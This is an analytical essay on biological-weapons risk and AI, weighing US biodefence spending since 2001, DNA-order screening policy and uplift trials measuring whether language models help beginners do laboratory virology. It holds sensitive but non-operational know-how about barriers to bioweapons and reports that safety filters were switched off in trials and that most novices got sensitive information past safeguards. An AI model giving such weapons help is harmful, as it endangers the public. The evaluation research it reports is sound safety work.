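Forecasters disagree most where the record offers the least evidence. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* describes an earlier tournament in which biorisk experts and superforecasters estimated the risks from engineered pathogens, with no past case that could have shown either group to be wrong. The experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 3 percent and the superforecasters put it at 0.8 percent, about a fourfold difference. For human extinction, the figures were 1 percent and 0.01 percent, a hundredfold difference.

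Police may also have stopped serious plots, in which case the danger without them would have been greater than the number of attacks suggests. This matters for a forecast only if prevention is about to get better or worse, because the past record already includes its effects. AI might make it worse by helping attackers avoid notice. But anyone who credits the police with preventing attacks needs evidence of the plots they stopped. One study that Righetti cites found that American lone attackers were arrested an average of 1,900 days after their first preparations, which doesn't suggest that the police catch most of them early.

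### A record from before AI

Nearly all of the 31 quiet years came before AI models began to outscore biologists in 2024. Even if the yearly risk since then were 1.5 percent, there would be a 96 percent chance of three quiet years.

The older record is still relevant to the parts of the risk that AI changes least. It is the best evidence about motive because it shows which weapons violent people choose and how few of them have tried to use disease, which no test of an AI model can show. It is a much worse guide to how many would succeed, because past failures depended on difficulties that AI might reduce. Projecting the record forward unchanged assumes that making a weapon will stay as hard as it was.

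Motives can change as well. Righetti notes that jihadist attacks in the West rose from fewer than five a year to more than 15 in the 2010s. Olvera thinks economic upheaval could leave more people angry enough to consider biological weapons. But Covid doesn't seem to have made ISIS or al-Qaeda more interested in biological weapons, even though it showed everyone what a pandemic can do.

Failed and abandoned attempts would reveal a change much sooner than successful attacks. If the number of serious biological plots rose from one a year to five, investigators who recorded them consistently could notice the increase within two or three years. American police have no general duty to report plots they stop, so a forecaster might not hear about the increase until one succeeded.

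## What followed when governments acted on the earlier alarms?

In 1998, President Clinton launched the first national effort to defend the United States against biological weapons, according to Richard Clarke's *Finding the right balance against bioterrorism* (1999). Clarke, who worked at the White House, wrote that the health department had become part of the national security apparatus for the first time. Some people thought the programme was too weak, while many others thought it exaggerated the threat. The government committed very large sums only after the attacks of 11 September and the anthrax letters.

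### Where the money went

Federal spending on preventing and defending against biological weapons rose from $1.3 billion in 2001 to $7.2 billion in 2004, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Federal Funding for Biological Weapons Prevention and Defense* (2007). Most of the money went to drugs, vaccines, protective equipment, disease surveillance and hospitals. Less than 2 percent went to efforts to stop governments and terrorists from getting the weapons.

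In *Assessing the Threat of Bioterrorism*, Leitenberg put total spending since 2001 at $64 billion by 2009, up from at least $33 billion in his 2006 count. He compared this with five American deaths from bioterrorism and about 99,000 deaths a year from infections caught in hospital. The comparison is a fair challenge to the government's priorities, but past deaths are a poor measure of a programme meant to limit a disaster that hasn't happened.

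If no attack came, how much of the money was wasted depends on what else it paid for. In *Federal Agency Biodefense Funding, FY2013-FY2014*, Sell and Watson (2013) counted $78.8 billion of civilian biodefence funding from 2001 to 2014, including the proposed budget for 2014. Of this, $64.9 billion (a different sum from Leitenberg's total) went to programmes that also had other goals, such as treating ordinary infections or preparing hospitals for any disaster, and only $13.9 billion went to programmes that dealt solely with deliberate attacks. Leitenberg had claimed almost the opposite, that a very large part of the money did nothing for general public health.

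Both claims may be true, because Sell and Watson sorted programmes by their stated goals. They counted biodefence research at the government's infectious disease institute as multipurpose because it included basic research on how microbes cause disease. Leitenberg looked at the institute's grants and found far more for anthrax than for organisms that kill thousands of people every year. Sell and Watson also worked at a research centre once run by Tara O'Toole, one of Dark Winter's designers, which gave them some reason to present the spending as broadly useful. Their $64.9 billion is best read as an upper limit on the money that helped with anything besides an attack.

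### With and without an attack

An invented example shows why the distinction matters when nobody knows how likely an attack is. Suppose a government will pay up to $10 million to save a life and must choose between two programmes. Each costs $100 million a year, so it must save at least ten lives a year on average to be worth funding. A network of detectors would save 2,000 lives in an attack and none otherwise. A hospital programme would save 1,000 lives in an attack, and ten a year in ordinary outbreaks. The table uses two of the yearly risks from the Forecasting Research Institute's survey.

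| | Lives saved a year if no attack ever comes | At a yearly risk of 0.3% | At a yearly risk of 1.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detectors | 0 | 6 | 30 |
| Hospital programme | 10 | 13 | 25 |

The hospital programme is worth its cost at every risk level in the table. The detectors are worth their cost only at the higher risk, where they are better value than the hospital programme. A government that can't tell which forecast is right should start with the hospitals.

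Congress paid for measures of this kind. *Giants on Clay Feet*, a history of public health laboratories, reports that $1.1 billion of a $2.9 billion bioterrorism bill in January 2002 went to preparedness, disease surveillance, laboratory networks and spare hospital capacity. Many of the country's roughly 2,000 public health laboratories bought equipment, hired staff and began identifying microbes by their genes, which helps trace food poisoning as well as anthrax. A laboratory network for food emergencies followed in 2004.

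But the surge in laboratory spending was brief. Under the budget proposed for 2014, funding for state and local preparedness was 30 percent below its 2002 level, and funding for hospital preparedness was 46 percent below its 2006 level. The proposal also added $250 million for Project BioShield, which is mainly useful in an attack.

### Project BioShield and the stockpile

Drug companies have little reason to develop a treatment for a disease that hardly anyone gets. Under Project BioShield, which became law in 2004, the government set aside $5.6 billion to back a promise to buy any such products that companies developed. *The pharmaceuticalisation of security* reports that after about ten years the programme had added 11 new products to the national emergency stockpile, and officials had bought tens of millions of doses. Not all 11 products protect against disease, because some of the contracts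 covered chemical, radiological and nuclear threats. People still disagreed about whether the programme had succeeded.

A stock of anthrax antitoxin has little use unless there is an attack. The same seemed true of smallpox vaccine until 2022, when mpox, a related disease, spread across the United States and health workers gave more than a million doses of a newer smallpox vaccine to people at risk. The government had started paying for vaccines of this type two decades earlier, and Sell and Watson list $120 million for scaling up production in the first years after 2001. The vaccine helped in a natural outbreak because the two viruses are similar, so the rest of the stockpile may not have a second use.

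Congress widened the purpose of the spending in 2006, when it created BARDA, an agency to develop drugs and vaccines for pandemic influenza and new diseases as well as for attacks. According to *Landscape of Push Funding in Antibiotic Research*, BARDA awarded $959 million for antibiotic development between 2010 and 2019. Leitenberg had complained in 2009 that the National Institutes of Health was spending only about $220 million a year on antibiotic resistance, and that a substantial part of this concerned biodefence agents. BARDA's programme partly met his objection, and it would be useful even if there were no threat of bioterrorism.

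### BioWatch

BioWatch, which began in 2003, draws air through filters in American cities. Technicians collect the filters and test them for a short list of dangerous organisms, hoping to detect a release before anyone falls ill. *Biosurveillance*, a review of such systems, puts the cost at about $13.7 million a year in 2005. Sell and Watson list $85 million for 2007 and $747 million for the eight years to 2014. The 2005 figure probably leaves out some costs, although the system also grew.

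BioWatch cost an average of $93 million a year. At $10 million per life, it would have had to save about nine lives a year to justify that cost. If a timely warning saved 1,000 people, BioWatch would need to detect one attack every 107 years. Even someone who thinks a large attack unlikely could accept this modest requirement, but the calculation assumes that BioWatch detects every attack. If it detected only one in four, an attack would have to come every 27 years.

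The Government Accountability Office concluded in 2015 that the Department of Homeland Security lacked reliable information about BioWatch's ability to detect an attack. The department had cancelled an automated replacement the year before. None of the system's alarms had turned out to be an attack. It did not help with influenza or Covid because it tests the air for only a few organisms.

### The smallpox campaign

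In December 2002 President Bush announced a plan to vaccinate about 500,000 health workers against smallpox, followed by as many as 10 million other health and emergency workers. Only about 40,000 civilians had volunteered by the time the campaign stalled in 2003. Leitenberg attributes the campaign partly to the effect of Dark Winter on Vice President Cheney. Officials also feared that Iraq had kept some of the virus.

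The vaccine used in the campaign contained a live virus and could cause serious illness. In earlier decades it had killed one or two of every million people who received it for the first time. At that rate, vaccinating 10 million people would have killed 10 to 20 of them even without an attack. Nurses deciding whether to volunteer had to weigh that known danger against an attack whose probability no official would estimate, and most declined.

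A vaccine in storage harms nobody, and it can still protect people who receive it within a few days of catching the virus. The government could buy enough for everyone and wait, which gave most of the protection without the injuries. But the first nurses to treat patients would then have had no immunity, which was a reason to vaccinate a small team in each region. The 40,000 volunteers could provide roughly that. The campaign missed its target, but it's much less clear that this left the country worse off.

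### More laboratories, more people with access

Leitenberg estimates that before 2001 perhaps several hundred scientists, in several dozen laboratories at most, worked with the organisms that the government now lists as especially dangerous. By August 2008 the government had authorised 14,797 people at 399 institutions to work with them. The infectious disease institute paid for two national and nine regional high-containment laboratories. *Emerging Infectious Diseases*, the institute's own account of the period, describes these laboratories as the secure space that the larger research programme needed.

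If the FBI was right that Bruce Ivins sent the anthrax letters, the main response to his attack gave thousands more people the kind of access that had made it possible. A Government Accountability Office official told Congress in 2009 that the growing number of researchers would "inevitably" raise the risk of an attack by one of them. Leitenberg writes that in Seth Carus's catalogue of past cases, terrorists and criminals preferred to get their organisms from laboratories and culture collections, and most of the thieves were insiders.

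The objection is sound but overstated. "Several hundred" is a guess about active scientists, while 14,797 comes from an official register, so the true increase may be much smaller than the thirtyfold rise these figures imply. Ivins also had access before the expansion. People who gained access later had to pass government checks, and nobody is publicly known to have repeated what he did. High-containment laboratories are also useful if no attack occurs, because scientists need them to study natural diseases such as Covid.

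Congress had tried to control access with a June 2002 law. Laboratories holding the listed organisms had to register, get approval before exchanging samples, keep inventories and check the reliability of some staff. Compliance was poor even at the institute where Ivins had worked. In 2009 the army reported finding 9,202 vials there that were missing from a database of about 66,000. Government inspectors had visited the previous September without noticing the problem. Such rules are worth having even if nobody plans an attack, since an untracked vial can also cause an accident, but they work only if someone checks the inventory against the vials actually in storage.

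Reviews of risky experiments had similar weaknesses. *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* calls it remarkable that officials and scientists had flagged so few studies as dangerous, given the billions spent on biodefence research. The small number is reassuring only if reviewers looked carefully, and Leitenberg cites a 2004 report which found that the local committees later chosen to review such experiments did not function in most places and that some existed only on paper.

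Stricter review can hinder useful research. Scientists reacted sharply when officials proposed going further than the 2002 law, and the vague wording of a newer policy on federally funded research with dangerous pathogens has worried some of them. In SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who favours tighter controls, says officials could apply the policy in ways ranging from "too permissive to too restrictive". Scientists who can't tell which experiments are allowed may drop useful ones.

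*Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge* argues that worrying about whether synthetic biology will help outsiders draws attention away from insiders in well-funded laboratories. Worrying about AI could have the same effect. A filter that keeps advice from beginners does not stop a trained scientist who already has the organism and knows how to grow it.

### Did pandemic influenza lose out?

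Some critics said that spending on bioterrorism took money away from preparations for pandemic influenza. As evidence of diversion, Leitenberg compares two parts of the Centers for Disease Control's budget. Between 2000 and 2008, funding for chronic disease stayed roughly flat while funding for bioterrorism rose steeply. This is good evidence of the government's priorities, but funding for chronic disease was not cut, and Congress might not have spent the extra money on health at all if it had been less afraid of terrorists. The comparison also doesn't cover influenza.

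The claim is strongest for the years before 2005, when the government was spending billions on biodefence and had not yet made a comparable effort against influenza. It is weaker after November 2005, when President Bush asked Congress for $7.1 billion to prepare for an influenza pandemic, slightly more than the government spent on all biological weapons defence the following year. Sell and Watson leave out money meant only for pandemic influenza, so their biodefence total can't show whether one programme grew at the other's expense.

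*Funding and Organization of US Federal Health Security Programs* (Watson and Watson, 2017) reports that by 2017 about 13 percent of a $12.9 billion budget for health emergencies (roughly $1.7 billion) went to bioterrorism, and 10 percent (roughly $1.3 billion) went to pandemic influenza and new diseases. More than half went to general measures that would help with either. These shares are researchers' estimates, because the government kept no systematic account. They are hard to defend as a ranking of the two dangers, since influenza has caused several pandemics in the past century and terrorists have caused none, but they don't suggest that influenza was severely underfunded.

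Al Mauroni, who directed an air force centre on weapons of mass destruction, made the opposite complaint in *Gauging the Risk from Bioterrorism* (Mauroni, 2014). He argued that combining the two problems had allowed health officials to put natural disease first, which left the government without a "viable bioterrorism program". He and Leitenberg can hardly both be right about the same money, but they may be right about different agencies. A research institute may have favoured anthrax while health departments worked on influenza. Mauroni has a point that preventing an attack requires people who study attackers, which hospitals can't do. But the loss of focus he describes is also why much of the money was useful without an attack.

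### Iraq, al-Qaeda and other countries

The most damaging decision connected with the earlier alarms was the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, not a biodefence measure. Peter Bergen argues that fear of terrorists with weapons of mass destruction helped lead to it. One of the Bush administration's main public justifications was that Iraq had built vehicles for making biological agents. That claim was false, and Leitenberg treats it as the leading example of how misinformation about biological weapons can encourage disastrous policies.

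The evidence supports little more than the claim that the alarms helped lead to the war in Iraq. The administration was also worried about nuclear and chemical weapons and had other reasons for wanting Saddam Hussein gone. The domestic programmes did not lead to the war, since a government can buy vaccine without invading another country. The war's deaths and expense therefore don't belong in an assessment of BioShield or BioWatch, but they do belong in an assessment of the alarms, because officials used the same fear to justify both the vaccine and the invasion.

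The warnings may also have encouraged terrorists to seek biological weapons. In April 1999 Ayman al-Zawahiri, al-Qaeda's second-in-command, wrote to a colleague that the group had become aware of these weapons only "when the enemy drew our attention to them" by repeatedly saying how easy they were to make. Leitenberg concludes that overheated American talk provoked al-Qaeda's programme. One sentence from one leader is weak evidence for this claim, but al-Zawahiri was writing privately about his own group's motives and had little reason to invent this. Public warnings that chatbots make biological weapons easy to produce could have the same effect, whether or not they are true.

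The number of national biodefence programmes reportedly rose from 13 in 1993 to 25 in 2007. "Bioweapons", Alan Pearson's review in *Issues in Science and Technology* of an earlier book by Leitenberg, explains why this could be dangerous. Defensive research on dangerous organisms can look like weapons work from outside, especially when it is secret, so one country's defence may become another's reason to start a programme. The increase doesn't prove that American spending led other countries to start programmes, since the anthrax letters and natural outbreaks such as SARS could also have prompted them.

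### Filters and DNA orders

The measures that governments and companies have taken or proposed since the AI-bio warnings began are much cheaper than those of 2002, but most are also narrower. An AI company's filter is useful only if someone would otherwise get harmful help from the model. If nobody seeks such help, the filter mainly delays some legitimate virologists or leaves them with a weaker model. Its protection may also be short-lived, since models that anyone can download are only months behind the best private ones. But a filter is easier to reverse than a laboratory building, because a company can loosen or remove it within days if it proves too strict.

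Screening synthetic DNA orders has wider support. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined biologists, former officials and DNA manufacturers in a letter asking Congress to require it. A national biotechnology commission, NSCEB (2026), counted 69 AI and national security leaders among those behind the letter. In the text, printed in GEN's *Open Letter* (2026), the signatories ask suppliers to check both the sequence and the customer, and to keep records so investigators can trace a threat to its source. They call the evidence about AI's present effect "genuinely mixed", which is more candid than most of the earlier alarms were. They add that support for screening "does not depend on any particular view of AI".

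That is true, because scientists could build a virus from mail-order DNA two decades before chatbots could discuss one. But support for screening depends on thinking that somebody might try to build one. Unlike the hospital programme, screening does nothing against influenza, so the argument for it depends on its low cost.

Gammack, the chief executive of a DNA company, writes in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that screening is expensive, delays some orders and occasionally means turning away a paying customer. He still wants binding rules, because a supplier that skips the checks can win the order. His company would gain if careless competitors had to bear the same expense. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) lists regulatory capture, in which an industry bends the rules to suit itself, among the risks. It is also easy for AI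 executives to support a rule whose costs fall mainly on another industry. These interests don't make the rule a bad one, but they are reasons for Congress to let independent experts write the details.

The White House acted first, with a policy that covers only federally funded research. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes the policy of 5 November 2026, which takes full effect in October 2027. Anyone receiving federal money for life sciences must buy synthetic DNA, and the machines that make it, from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must use screening software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology has verified, check their customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. A researcher can lose their funding over a violation and be barred from federal money for up to five years.

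ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* made buying from suppliers that screen a condition of US federal research funding. The new policy that replaced it adds real penalties and outside verification, where the 2024 framework relied largely on suppliers' own statements. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* ("US Issues New Rules on Synthetic DNA") (王, 2026), a Chinese report based on coverage in *Science*, overlooks the 2024 framework when it says that screening had been voluntary and that the government had never before required researchers to use approved suppliers.

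Tom Inglesby, another of Dark Winter's designers, has estimated that about three-quarters of American customers for synthetic DNA receive federal funds. The policy may remove a smaller share of the danger, since a cult or a lone attacker is unlikely to hold a federal grant. Many suppliers will probably screen all their customers, but they don't have to. A Senate bill Tom Cotton introduced in January 2026 would cover all suppliers, and the House has a similar bill. Hopkins suggests that foreign companies might also adopt screening to keep selling to Americans.

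The burden on researchers will depend on how well the government runs the system. The Institute of Standards and Technology has much to do in little time, and Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford, told *Science* that its funding was uncertain. Kevin Esvelt, who welcomed the policy, expected it to give university safety officers a huge amount of extra work. One scientist's violation can also count against a whole university, which may make administrators more cautious than the rules require. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins called screening necessary but only one tool among many. She wanted more money for vaccines and hospitals, which would be needed in any pandemic, natural or deliberate.

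## Is hands-on skill still the barrier, and does AI supply it?

Screening DNA orders matters most if the people it stops could have turned the DNA into a working virus. Sceptics doubt that many could, because they think the main obstacle is tacit knowledge, the skill that comes with practice. If they are right, a chatbot that supplies only words would not remove most of the obstacle. Since 2024, researchers have been testing this claim with volunteers, first on paper and then in a laboratory.

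### What written instructions leave out

In Hear This Idea's *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley criticises analysts for treating biological weapons like nuclear ones. Biological equipment has peaceful uses, so anyone can buy it, and the analysts concluded that the weapons must be easy to make. She thinks they never looked hard enough at what was stopping people who already had the equipment. Her view comes from an oral history of the American and Soviet weapons programmes.

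She answers in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* that scientists know more than they can write down. Some of this knowledge is personal. It builds up over years, and its owner may be unaware of part of it, so a colleague can acquire it only by working alongside that person for a long time. Other knowledge is spread across a team, with no member having all of it, and tends to disappear when the team breaks up. Olvera's *Tacit Knowledge* stresses muscle memory and trained senses, which scientists develop under a mentor and not by reading.

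Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's two main examples are the Soviet anthrax and smallpox weapons. In both cases, the factory had detailed instructions and samples, but its staff could not make the weapon until the original designers came to help. Instructions describe work in one laboratory, and another laboratory has different equipment, materials and people. The anthrax weapon took five years to produce at Stepnogorsk, and even then it differed from the one designed in Russia.

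Ben Ouagrham-Gormley gives management as much weight as skill. Secret programmes usually start with little expertise, and their precautions against discovery also keep staff from learning from one another. This would explain why well-funded governments sometimes got poor results. It also leads her to favour policies that disrupt a programme, such as export controls, which can force it to buy mismatched equipment from several suppliers and then spend months making the pieces work together. In *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?*, Kathleen Vogel similarly argued that analysts should study how scientists work together as well as what their tools can do.

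The Soviet cases are good evidence that even professionals can fail when they work from written instructions. The Soviet factories needed visitors who could look at what had gone wrong and suggest what to change. A chatbot, unlike a document, can answer questions, but the Soviet cases don't show whether AI can do for a beginner what those visitors did for the factory staff.

### The Norwegian bomb-maker

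In the RAND paper *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that safety assessors should stop relying on tacit knowledge as a barrier. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), an essay from the University of Virginia, explains their reasoning and traces the idea of tacit knowledge to two twentieth-century thinkers. The economist Friedrich Hayek used it to describe the local knowledge that buyers and sellers act on but often can't express. Michael Polanyi argued that science depends on know-how handed down through practice and tradition.

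Brent and McKelvey define tacit knowledge as knowledge for a technical project that people cannot easily put into words, so by their definition it stops being tacit once someone does. They divide the supposed barrier into separate abilities, such as choosing between methods or finding out why something failed, and argue that a language model could give useful guidance on each.

Brent and McKelvey's main example is Anders Breivik, the far-right terrorist who bombed government offices in Oslo in 2011. Breivik had no real scientific training, but he learned to do difficult chemical work from the internet and built a large bomb. His notes, part laboratory diary and part manual for imitators, describe practical constraints, choices and repeated problems he had to solve. Brent and McKelvey say his work was easily more complex than scientists' laboratory work with animal viruses.

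Breivik's success shows that an untrained person working alone can complete a long technical project from written sources, but it is much weaker evidence about biology. A beginner can get through a task with many steps if each mistake is easy to see. Cells and microbes vary from batch to batch, become contaminated and die, often without any sign that a beginner would recognise. Aum Shinrikyo, whose chemists killed people while its biologists harmed nobody, is a closer comparison, but an imperfect one because the biologists probably never had a dangerous strain.

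Breivik is also a single case, and people study him because he succeeded. An estimate of how often self-taught bomb-makers succeed would have to include the ones who gave up or were caught. Much of the detail comes from his own account, which he wrote to inspire followers.

His case is also a weak example for a warning about AI, because he used only the internet. If his success does carry over to biology, a determined beginner could have made a virus from written sources in 2011, and AI adds less than the warning implies. Brent and McKelvey could reply that few people are as persistent as Breivik and that AI lets less persistent people get as far. That may be true, but testing it requires comparing people of ordinary persistence with and without AI.

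Brent and McKelvey's other evidence comes from conversations with three 2024 models, made by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. They report that the models gave accurate guidance on recovering a live virus from synthetic DNA, and conclude that such models can already guide a motivated user to a biological weapon. But nobody followed the guidance in a laboratory, and the people asking the questions knew what to ask and could recognise a good answer. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley objects that beginners can do neither.

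### Techniques and judgement

Three scientists at SecureBio and four colleagues tried in October 2026 to separate the skills that the phrase "tacit knowledge" lumps together. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, rank them by how long they take to learn:

| Skill | Time to learn, by their estimate |
|---|---|
| Basic manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without |
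| Running a procedure in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a procedure to local conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that nobody has documented | Years |

Jia and colleagues accept that expert judgement is a real barrier, but think critics overrate the difficulty of the manual work. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedicine in 2022, and some 7,500 students a year enter iGEM, a competition to engineer living things. Jia and colleagues also say the simplest route to misuse needs only basic skills.

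Their ranking is an improvement on a single barrier that someone either has or hasn't crossed. But the students they count had teachers, classmates and working laboratories, which a secretive attacker would mostly lack. The figures show that many people can learn these skills when taught, but they don't show that many could teach themselves. The claim about the simplest route matters even more, and outsiders can't easily check it because a convincing public demonstration would be dangerous.

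### Trials on paper

The earliest uplift trials involved no laboratory work. In a study that RAND published in January 2024, small teams planned a biological attack, some using only the internet and others also using one of two language models. The plans made with and without a model did not differ significantly. Teams with one model scored slightly lower than the internet-only teams, and teams with the other scored slightly higher. The models still had their safeguards and often refused to help, so the results partly reflect those refusals.

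In its own 2025 planning trial, Anthropic removed the model's safeguards, and participants who used Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as those who had only the internet. Anthropic presents this as an important update to the earlier result. Newer models had improved, but removing the safeguards could also have raised scores, so comparing the two trials can't show how much of the change came from better models. A plan can earn most of the available points and still fail because of one serious mistake, so a score 2.53 times as high doesn't make an attack 2.53 times as likely to succeed.

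In February 2026 Scale AI published a larger test of knowledge, run with SecureBio and researchers at Oxford and Berkeley. Beginners worked on difficult biology problems on a computer, spending up to 13 hours on the longest. According to the study's abstract, reproduced by OpenTrain, beginners with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95 percent confidence interval, 2.63 to 6.87). Those with models also beat experts on three of the four sets of questions that had expert scores. Nearly 90 percent said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

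On many of the questions, however, the models did better alone than the beginners did with the models' help. The beginners did not make full use of the models' ability, even on questions that involved no laboratory work.

### The Active Site trial

Before 2025, laboratory studies had ten participants or fewer. Anthropic's pilot, for example, had eight. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger study run in the summer of 2025 by Active Site, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Active Site recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. A statistician assigned 77 at random to use language models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI and had their safety filters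 switched off.

Participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Everyone received four hours of training in using AI before the assignment, but no laboratory training beyond safety. They received goals without instructions and had to pick materials from an inventory that included useless ones. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

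The three core tasks were keeping cells alive and growing, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus. Together they modelled the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

| Result | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Completed the cell task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Completed the cell task, among regular attenders | 79.7% | 62.5% |

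The AI group did slightly worse on the core tasks, but the difference was far from statistically significant. It had higher success rates on four of the trial's five tasks, which included two tests of measurement as well as the core tasks. It also finished the cell task about six days sooner, and more of its members reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

The AI group's greater speed on the cell task was statistically significant, but its higher success rate was significant only among people who had attended at least 35 sessions. That second result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers tested several tasks, which made it more likely that at least one result would be significant by chance. Excluding people who dropped out can also make the groups less comparable.

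After the main analysis, Hong and colleagues combined the data from all the tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI made a beginner 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes a lower chance of success, no effect, and more than double the chance. Under the model, the probability that AI helped at all was about 86 percent.

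### What nine completions can show

Only nine people in the trial completed the core tasks. Two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead, at 7.8 percent. Active Site explains in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that the chance of completing all three tasks is the product of the chances of completing each.

The organisers had expected many more successes. They chose the size of the trial assuming that 18.8 percent of the internet group and 40.4 percent of the AI group would finish. Outside forecasters predicted 12 and 27 percent, which was also too high. Because so few participants finished, the trial had little statistical power, meaning it had little chance of detecting a real effect.

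The researchers calculated that the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing the core tasks, which would have raised the completion rate from 6.6 to about 12 percent. It had a 73 percent chance of detecting a tripling of the odds, which would have raised the rate to about 17 percent. A government would want to know about either change.

The study would probably have detected a dramatic gain from AI. The 95 percent interval for the core tasks ran from about a quarter of the internet group's rate to 2.62 times that rate, so the results are hard to reconcile with AI turning large numbers of beginners into competent laboratory workers. There is also no sign that small gains on each task compounded over the sequence. A 1.42-fold gain on each of three independent tasks would multiply to almost threefold, just outside the interval, and the researchers'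 combined model put the gain for the core tasks at only 1.32-fold.

Five of the 76 people in the internet group completed the core tasks without AI or a teacher. Luca Righetti, a senior author of the trial, told Hindustan Times that nobody should dismiss the fact that beginners had managed to make a virus at all. That is a fair reason not to treat manual skill as an absolute barrier. But the participants did the tasks separately, in simplified form, with a laboratory and materials supplied, and the virus was harmless. Hong and colleagues caution that their results don't show that participants could set up a laboratory or carry out a whole project.

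### What the chatbots got wrong

The low completion rate at first seemed to support the sceptics. In the AI group, 60 people requested materials for the DNA task and 56 apparently asked for the right ones, but only 12 completed it. The other 44 appeared to know what to do but lack the skill to do it.

In November 2026, researchers from SecureBio and RAND re-examined the chatbot transcripts and laboratory notebooks. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans) reports that many of the 56 participants had requested several items, only some of them correct. The notebooks showed what each person had used in a final attempt. Twenty-seven had used the wrong pieces of DNA, and four more had used the wrong method. Only 29 had tried something that could have worked. The 12 who succeeded were 41 percent of those 29 and 21 percent of the original 56.

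The models often gave incorrect advice on choosing the pieces, even though this was a computer task, where a language model should have been most useful. Joe Torres, another senior author of the trial, told Hindustan Times that the models would "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that the small uplift may be due partly to the models' mistakes as well as to a lack of manual skill. Their figures support this, but also show the limits of correcting the mistakes. Of the 60 people, 29 used a workable approach, and 17 of those still failed the DNA task. If all 60 had used a workable approach and succeeded at the same 41 percent rate, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. If that had doubled the number completing all three tasks, the total would have risen from four to eight, which still would not have been significantly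 more than the internet group's five. Even these estimates may be too high, because the people who found a workable approach were perhaps also more careful workers.

A developer can correct a model's bad advice for every user at once by releasing a better model, but each beginner has to practise manual skills separately. Rodriguez and colleagues say that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes the researchers had found, and that they give better answers to badly written questions. Torres also thought that newer models were less likely to invent plausible but wrong sequences. Both observations are about the advice itself, and nobody has yet reported a trial in which beginners used it.

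Better models still make other mistakes. When biology experts used Anthropic's Mythos to plan a catastrophic attack, one evaluator noted that it had suggested steps "which would actually guarantee failure". An expert may catch such an error, but the people who most need a model's help are the least able to tell when the help is bad, which Ben Ouagrham-Gormley calls a paradox of uplift. This would matter less if the advice became reliable enough that nobody had to check it, but even a rare mistake can ruin a project with many steps.

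Hong and colleagues had expected the manual work in the cell task to be hard because scientists traditionally learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of the internet group completed it. This supports Jia and colleagues' view that people can learn basic techniques within weeks. Their article isn't independent of the transcript analysis, since both come from SecureBio and share an author, but the trial's cell-task results came from a different organisation a year earlier.

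### Why good answers don't always help

Language models outscore experts on written biology tests, yet they gave beginners little measurable help in the laboratory. Experts write the test questions in technical language and include the relevant facts. A beginner has to notice that something is wrong, work out which details matter and describe them. Hong and colleagues suggest that the tests may therefore be a better guide to how much a model would help a trained scientist than a beginner.

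A similar gap exists in medicine. The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which nearly 1,300 people read about a patient's symptoms and decided what was wrong and what to do. Language models do very well on tests of medical knowledge, but people who used them made no better decisions than people who relied on web searches or their own judgement. Users often didn't know what information the model needed, and its replies mixed good advice with bad. The task involved no manual work, so a lack of hands-on skill can't explain the result.

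Communication probably caused some of the trouble at Active Site too. Participants in the AI group sent an average of 23 messages a day, but 40 percent never showed a model a picture of their work. But those who uploaded more pictures, or used the models more, did no better on the cell task. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource. Watching someone handle cells may teach things that a written answer leaves out, and Olvera and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley make a similar point about learning beside an expert. The participants' answers also suggest that a recording can sometimes replace the expert.

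Between the second and eighth weeks of the trial, the AI group became less convinced that the models were helping, while the internet group became more convinced that the models would have helped. Like the forecasters, the internet group was guessing about a tool it couldn't use.

Expert judgement may be harder for AI to supply than technique. In *LabBench*, a company's own test, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) found that the best AI agents met only about 40 percent of the criteria when choosing a laboratory's next experiment.

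### An ageing result

The trial began in June 2025 with models such as OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4. GPT-5 arrived on day 28 of 39, and Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35, too late to make much difference. Companies have since replaced all of these models, and the AI group's results describe models that were more than a year old by late 2026. The internet group's results will stay useful for much longer, because beginners' manual skills don't change with each model release.

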